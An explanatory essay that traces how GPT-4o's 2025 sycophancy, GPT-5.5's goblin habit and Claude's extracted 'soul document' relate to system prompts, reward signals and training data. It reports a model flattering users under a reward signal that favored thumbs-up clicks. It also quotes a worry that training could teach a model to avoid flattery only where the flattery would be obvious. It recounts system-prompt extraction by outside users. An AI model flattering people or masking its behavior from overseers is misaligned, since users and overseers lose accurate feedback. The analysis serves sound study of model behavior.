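Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, presents the prompts from before and after the fix, both extracted by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator. The earlier prompt included the sentence "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The later one lacked this sentence and instructed ChatGPT to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

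The match was persuasive because an employee had blamed a prompt, the two texts came from the right days, and a chatbot that copies its users' mood might well end up encouraging them. Willison presented the earlier text as the prompt "that caused the sycophancy". The next day, Willison (2025) quoted ChatGPT's praise for a plan to sell excrement as a gag gift ("it's genius"). OpenAI still had not confirmed that removing the "vibe" line was part of the fix, but Willison decided to believe it was "in the absence of a denial".

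Willison later updated the first post to say that OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase wasn't the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The update is our only source for OpenAI's confirmation. Willison doesn't quote it, and neither of the two accounts that OpenAI published on its website mentions the phrase.

The "vibe" sentence predates the update. It already appears in a copy of the prompt from March 27, four weeks earlier, and it is still in Pliny's copy from April 25, *ChatGPT_4o_04-25-2025.txt* (pliny, 2025). By then, the passage around it had changed to include new instructions to keep follow-up questions short and to use the search tool when a user accepts the offer of a picture. McLaughlin may have been thinking of changes like these, but none of them instructs the model to give praise.

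The line also appears, nearly word for word, in a prompt for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, dated April 16 and posted on Pliny's GitHub account, elder-plinius (2025). Yet One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* reports a stark difference in flattery between GPT-4o and o3 even before the update. The prompts differ in many other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the sentence didn't have the same effect on every model that received it.

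### Two fixes in two days

OpenAI changed the prompt late on Sunday, April 27, because it could do that quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The table shows what users received at each stage.

| Dates in 2025 | Weights | Prompt | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Old | "Vibe" line | Already increasing |
| April 25 to 27 | New | "Vibe" line | Much worse |
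| From the night of April 27 until the rollback | New | Rule against flattery | OpenAI gave no figures |

Between the first two rows, the weights changed but the line stayed the same, so the line alone can't explain why the flattery got worse. It may still have contributed, since it could have had a stronger effect on the new weights than on the old ones. It could also have encouraged the milder flattery that users had noticed earlier.

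The prompt fix doesn't show whether the deleted line contributed to the flattery, because the same edit also added a rule against flattery. Any improvement on Monday morning might have been due to the rule alone. To test the line's effect, OpenAI would have had to run the new weights with the line deleted and nothing in its place.

McLaughlin's remark was misleading for a different reason. A company's employees are a good source on what its prompt contains, but McLaughlin also named a cause, days before OpenAI published its full explanation.

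### What OpenAI had changed in training

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on May 2, OpenAI said the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

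An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training ranks answers by a weighted average of two scores:

total = w × primary score + (1 − w) × thumbs score

A frank answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w, the weight on the primary signal, is 0.8, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Lowering w therefore makes training more likely to produce flattery, even though each signal's scores are unchanged and nobody has asked for flattery.

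Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests how OpenAI turned clicks into a score. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person has preferred one to the other. A click applies to a single answer, so OpenAI seems to have trained a model to predict whether the user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lambert thinks this score was too easy to raise, and that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. Thumbs-up clicks also come from the person who asked the question, and Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when that person judges the answer.

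OpenAI's tests had not caught the new model's sycophancy before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy.

The training explanation fits the dates much better than the prompt explanation, and OpenAI had access to the training records. However, the company called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not publish how much each change contributed. It also said users' saved memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a blog post, notes that OpenAI's account does not make clear whether the update also changed the system prompt.

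### The ban on goblins

As one remedy, OpenAI promised to let users choose from several default personalities. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, told Reddit users that ready-made personalities would be easier to understand than "30 sliders on traits", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*. ChatGPT later offered a personality called "Nerdy", and training for it led to a much sillier failure.

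The public learned of that failure from an instruction written to correct it. *Quoting OpenAI Codex base_instructions* (Willison, April 28, 2026) reproduced a line from the prompt that OpenAI had posted for its coding agent. The line, which appears twice in the prompt, told GPT-5.5 never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's query.

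OpenAI had published the text itself, so it was known to be genuine, but the reason for including it was unclear. Gizmodo considered whether the creatures were canary words, which a company plants in a prompt to detect attacks, but thought that such words would be more random. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Nick Pash of the Codex team denied this.

The obvious explanation for the ban was that GPT-5.5 talked about goblins too much. Barron Roth, a Google employee, soon searched his chats with agents that ran on GPT-5.5 and found that at least one had used the word "goblin" several times in one day. Pash replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the ban. Roth's agents ran in OpenClaw, a different program from Codex, so the habit did not depend on Codex's prompt.

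In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison writes that a system prompt can often be interpreted as a list of "things the model used to do before it was told not to do them". The two OpenAI cases support this. The rule against flattery in GPT-4o's revised prompt described the real problem, even though the cause was not in the line it replaced.

A corrective instruction is good evidence that the company knew of a problem. It is weaker evidence of how common the problem was, because a company may ban something that happened only a few times but was very embarrassing. The instruction may also be left over from an earlier model that had the problem. Other prohibitions are precautions against things that have never happened.

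People who write prompts have information that would help tell these cases apart. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, as saying that you write down tests and then "find a system prompt that passes them". By this account, a line may be in the prompt because it improved the result of a particular test. That test would show which behavior the company was worried about, but the published prompt doesn't include it.

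The ban may not have fully worked, either. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user who still saw mentions of goblins and gremlins after the update that should have curbed them. Someone who studied every line of Codex's prompt, including the ban, could hardly have guessed that the habit began with a ChatGPT personality that OpenAI had withdrawn the month before.

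### The "Nerdy" personality

OpenAI published its explanation the day after Willison quoted the ban. It had first investigated in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include the two words in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

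GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in March 2026. Some users complained that the word came up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. When OpenAI looked at which conversations contained the goblins, it found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. Dividing each share of the mentions by the matching share of the responses gives the relative rates:

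(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, then, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

The personality worked through a system prompt that told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Someone with this prompt and the figure of 78 would probably have blamed the prompt, and OpenAI agrees that it partly explains the habit. But the published excerpt doesn't mention any creatures. The people who chose Nerdy may also have been unusually fond of fantasy games, so some mentions of goblins may have been relevant.

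A third of the mentions of goblins appeared in responses that didn't use the Nerdy prompt, so deleting the prompt could not have removed them.

### The reward for creatures

OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying the habit. With help from Codex, it took answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. It then checked how each reward signal had scored the two groups. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving the answers with those words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets.

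The 76.2% figure shows how consistently the signal favored creatures across datasets, but not how strongly. OpenAI doesn't state the number of datasets, which affects how easily chance could have produced the result. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with creatures favored in 16. If the signal had been equally likely to favor or disfavor creatures in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would have favored them in 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. A chance result is somewhat more likely than that because OpenAI looked at several signals and picked out the most striking one. With more datasets at the same percentage, chance would be a less likely explanation.

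The signal may have been rewarding playful answers in general, which tend to include creatures among other things. This would have made little difference to the model, because reinforcement learning makes a highly rated answer more likely as a whole, including any goblins in it.

The reward explained why the Nerdy prompt produced so many goblins. To find out why goblins also appeared without that prompt, OpenAI measured how often the model mentioned them at different points in training, with and without the prompt. The table illustrates the method with invented numbers.

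| Mentions per 100,000 answers | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 800 | 4,000 |
| Without the Nerdy prompt | 10 | 50 |

Comparing the rows shows that the prompt makes goblins 80 times as common here, and comparing the columns shows that training makes them five times as common in both rows. OpenAI could measure all four combinations.

OpenAI's audit found that as mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common in answers written with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers written with the prompt, so it concluded that the habit had transferred to the model's other answers. Given the audit's findings, this is the most likely explanation, though something else in training could in principle have raised both rates at once. Repeating the training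 without the Nerdy reward would be the best way to rule that out, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so.

### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

Besides transfer within one round of training, the problem also came from reusing text that models had written. AI companies train models on text from earlier models, which can turn a small habit into a lasting one. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to include goblins. The model then writes more answers with goblins in them, and the company reuses some of these as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the text it is given. After that, the model mentions goblins even more readily.

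When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as words the model overused, which explains the list of banned creatures in Codex's prompt. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, and the list doesn't include frogs.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored them and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers. The habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. Employees noticed it as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex,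 and OpenAI added the ban.

For users who liked the goblins, OpenAI included a command that removes the ban. The command takes GPT-5.5's instructions from a file that Codex keeps on the user's computer, deletes every line containing the word "goblins", including both copies of the ban, and saves the rest in a temporary file. It then starts Codex with the shortened instructions.

This gives outsiders an unusually good removal test, though OpenAI published no figures for the comparison. A user would probably need many coding sessions to measure the difference, since even a bad verbal habit affects only some answers.

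### What remains when the prompt is gone

Prompt text can't show what a company rewarded in training, which examples the model learned from, or why the model interprets an instruction as it does. The phrase "playful use of language" could just as well have led to puns, but GPT-5.4 associated it with goblins because earlier answers in that style had received high scores when they mentioned goblins. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, similarly told Goldman that a company that tries to teach a model not to flatter might instead teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious".

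A simple way to look for the influence of training is to send the model the conversations that led to the failure through an API, with no system prompt, enough times to estimate the failure rate. If the model still fails at about the same rate, the product's prompt probably isn't needed to explain the failure. If the failures disappear, something in the prompt or the rest of the product was contributing. Roth's OpenClaw chats were an informal version of this test, although OpenClaw supplies its own instructions.

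A tester who uses the API may not have removed all the instructions, because the company may add hidden text of its own, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5. The API may also run different weights from the app, and it leaves out the search results and saved memories that the app normally adds. A failure that vanishes in the API might have come from any of these differences.

Removing the system prompt also removes its corrective instructions, so a model without its usual prompt can behave worse than the product does. Testing GPT-5.5 without the Codex prompt would reveal more about its training than testing Codex would, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often Codex users see goblins mentioned.

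The result is also easy to overinterpret when a failure needs both the prompt and the weights. Suppose a model mentions goblins only when it has the Nerdy prompt. A tester who removes the prompt would find no goblins and might conclude that training had nothing to do with them, even though a model with different training might not mention them with the same prompt. To see the contribution of the weights, the tester would have to keep the prompt and change the model, for example by using an earlier version. The o3 and o4-mini prompt with the "vibe" line allows a rough comparison of this kind.

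It would also be a mistake to conclude that a prompt played no part in a model's training because removing it doesn't change the model's answers now. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt, so a removal test would correctly show that the prompt wasn't causing the mentions at that point. But OpenAI had trained an earlier model to write in the style the prompt described, and the results had ended up in GPT-5.5's training data.

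### The document in Claude's weights

In at least one case, users who asked for a system prompt recovered a text that a company had used in training. In late 2025, Richard Weiss tried to extract Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt on the day Anthropic released the model, and some of the replies included a section called "soul_overview". *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss as saying that Claude models since Claude 4 had tended to invent sections at the beginning of their system prompts, so this section at first looked like another invention. But it was unusually specific, and when Weiss had Claude regenerate the reply ten times, the only difference was one missing remark in parentheses.

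Weiss eventually obtained a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character and values. It begins with Anthropic's reasons for developing a technology it considers dangerous, and later covers topics such as how Claude should treat suspicious instructions in automated tasks.

The near-perfect repetition made it unlikely that Claude was composing the text from scratch each time, but it didn't show whether the text was in the system prompt or in the weights.

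Other evidence suggested that the document came from the weights. It was not in the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and it was far too long to be part of it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts a later version at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published prompt for Opus 4.5. The published prompt was therefore roughly 3,500 tokens long, a quarter of the length of the text Weiss had extracted. The document also discusses what "the original system prompt" may permit, which would be a slightly odd way for a system prompt to refer to itself.

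None of this was conclusive, because Anthropic leaves some instructions out of the published prompt. A stronger test would be to ask for the document through the API with no system prompt. If Claude still produced it, the text would have to come from the weights or from hidden text Anthropic was adding to the request. Adding 14,000 hidden tokens to every request would be expensive and might show up in the token counts developers receive.

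In early December, Askell confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's Soul* and The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* both reported the confirmation. Anthropic's staff had also been using the name "soul doc".

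In January 2026, Anthropic released the full document as Claude's constitution. It was two and a half times as long as the text Weiss had extracted. Some or all of the extra text may have been added after Opus 4.5 learned from the document, since Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising it.

The document reveals much more about Claude's training than a system prompt could, but it doesn't include the reward signals or the other examples that Claude learned from. It also doesn't show how well the training worked. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Lambert would still rather have such a document than a system prompt, because outsiders can use it to learn what the company was trying to achieve and to recognize a failure as a mistake.

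Explanations of Claude's behavior that cite a matching passage in its training document are harder to test than those people drew from GPT-4o's system prompt. Willison suggests that the document's warning about malicious instructions could help explain why Opus 4.5 resists such attacks better than other models. That is plausible, but Anthropic may also have trained Claude on examples of these attacks. A tester can delete a passage from a system prompt and run the model again, but to test a passage in the training document, Anthropic would have to train another copy of the model without it and compare the two.
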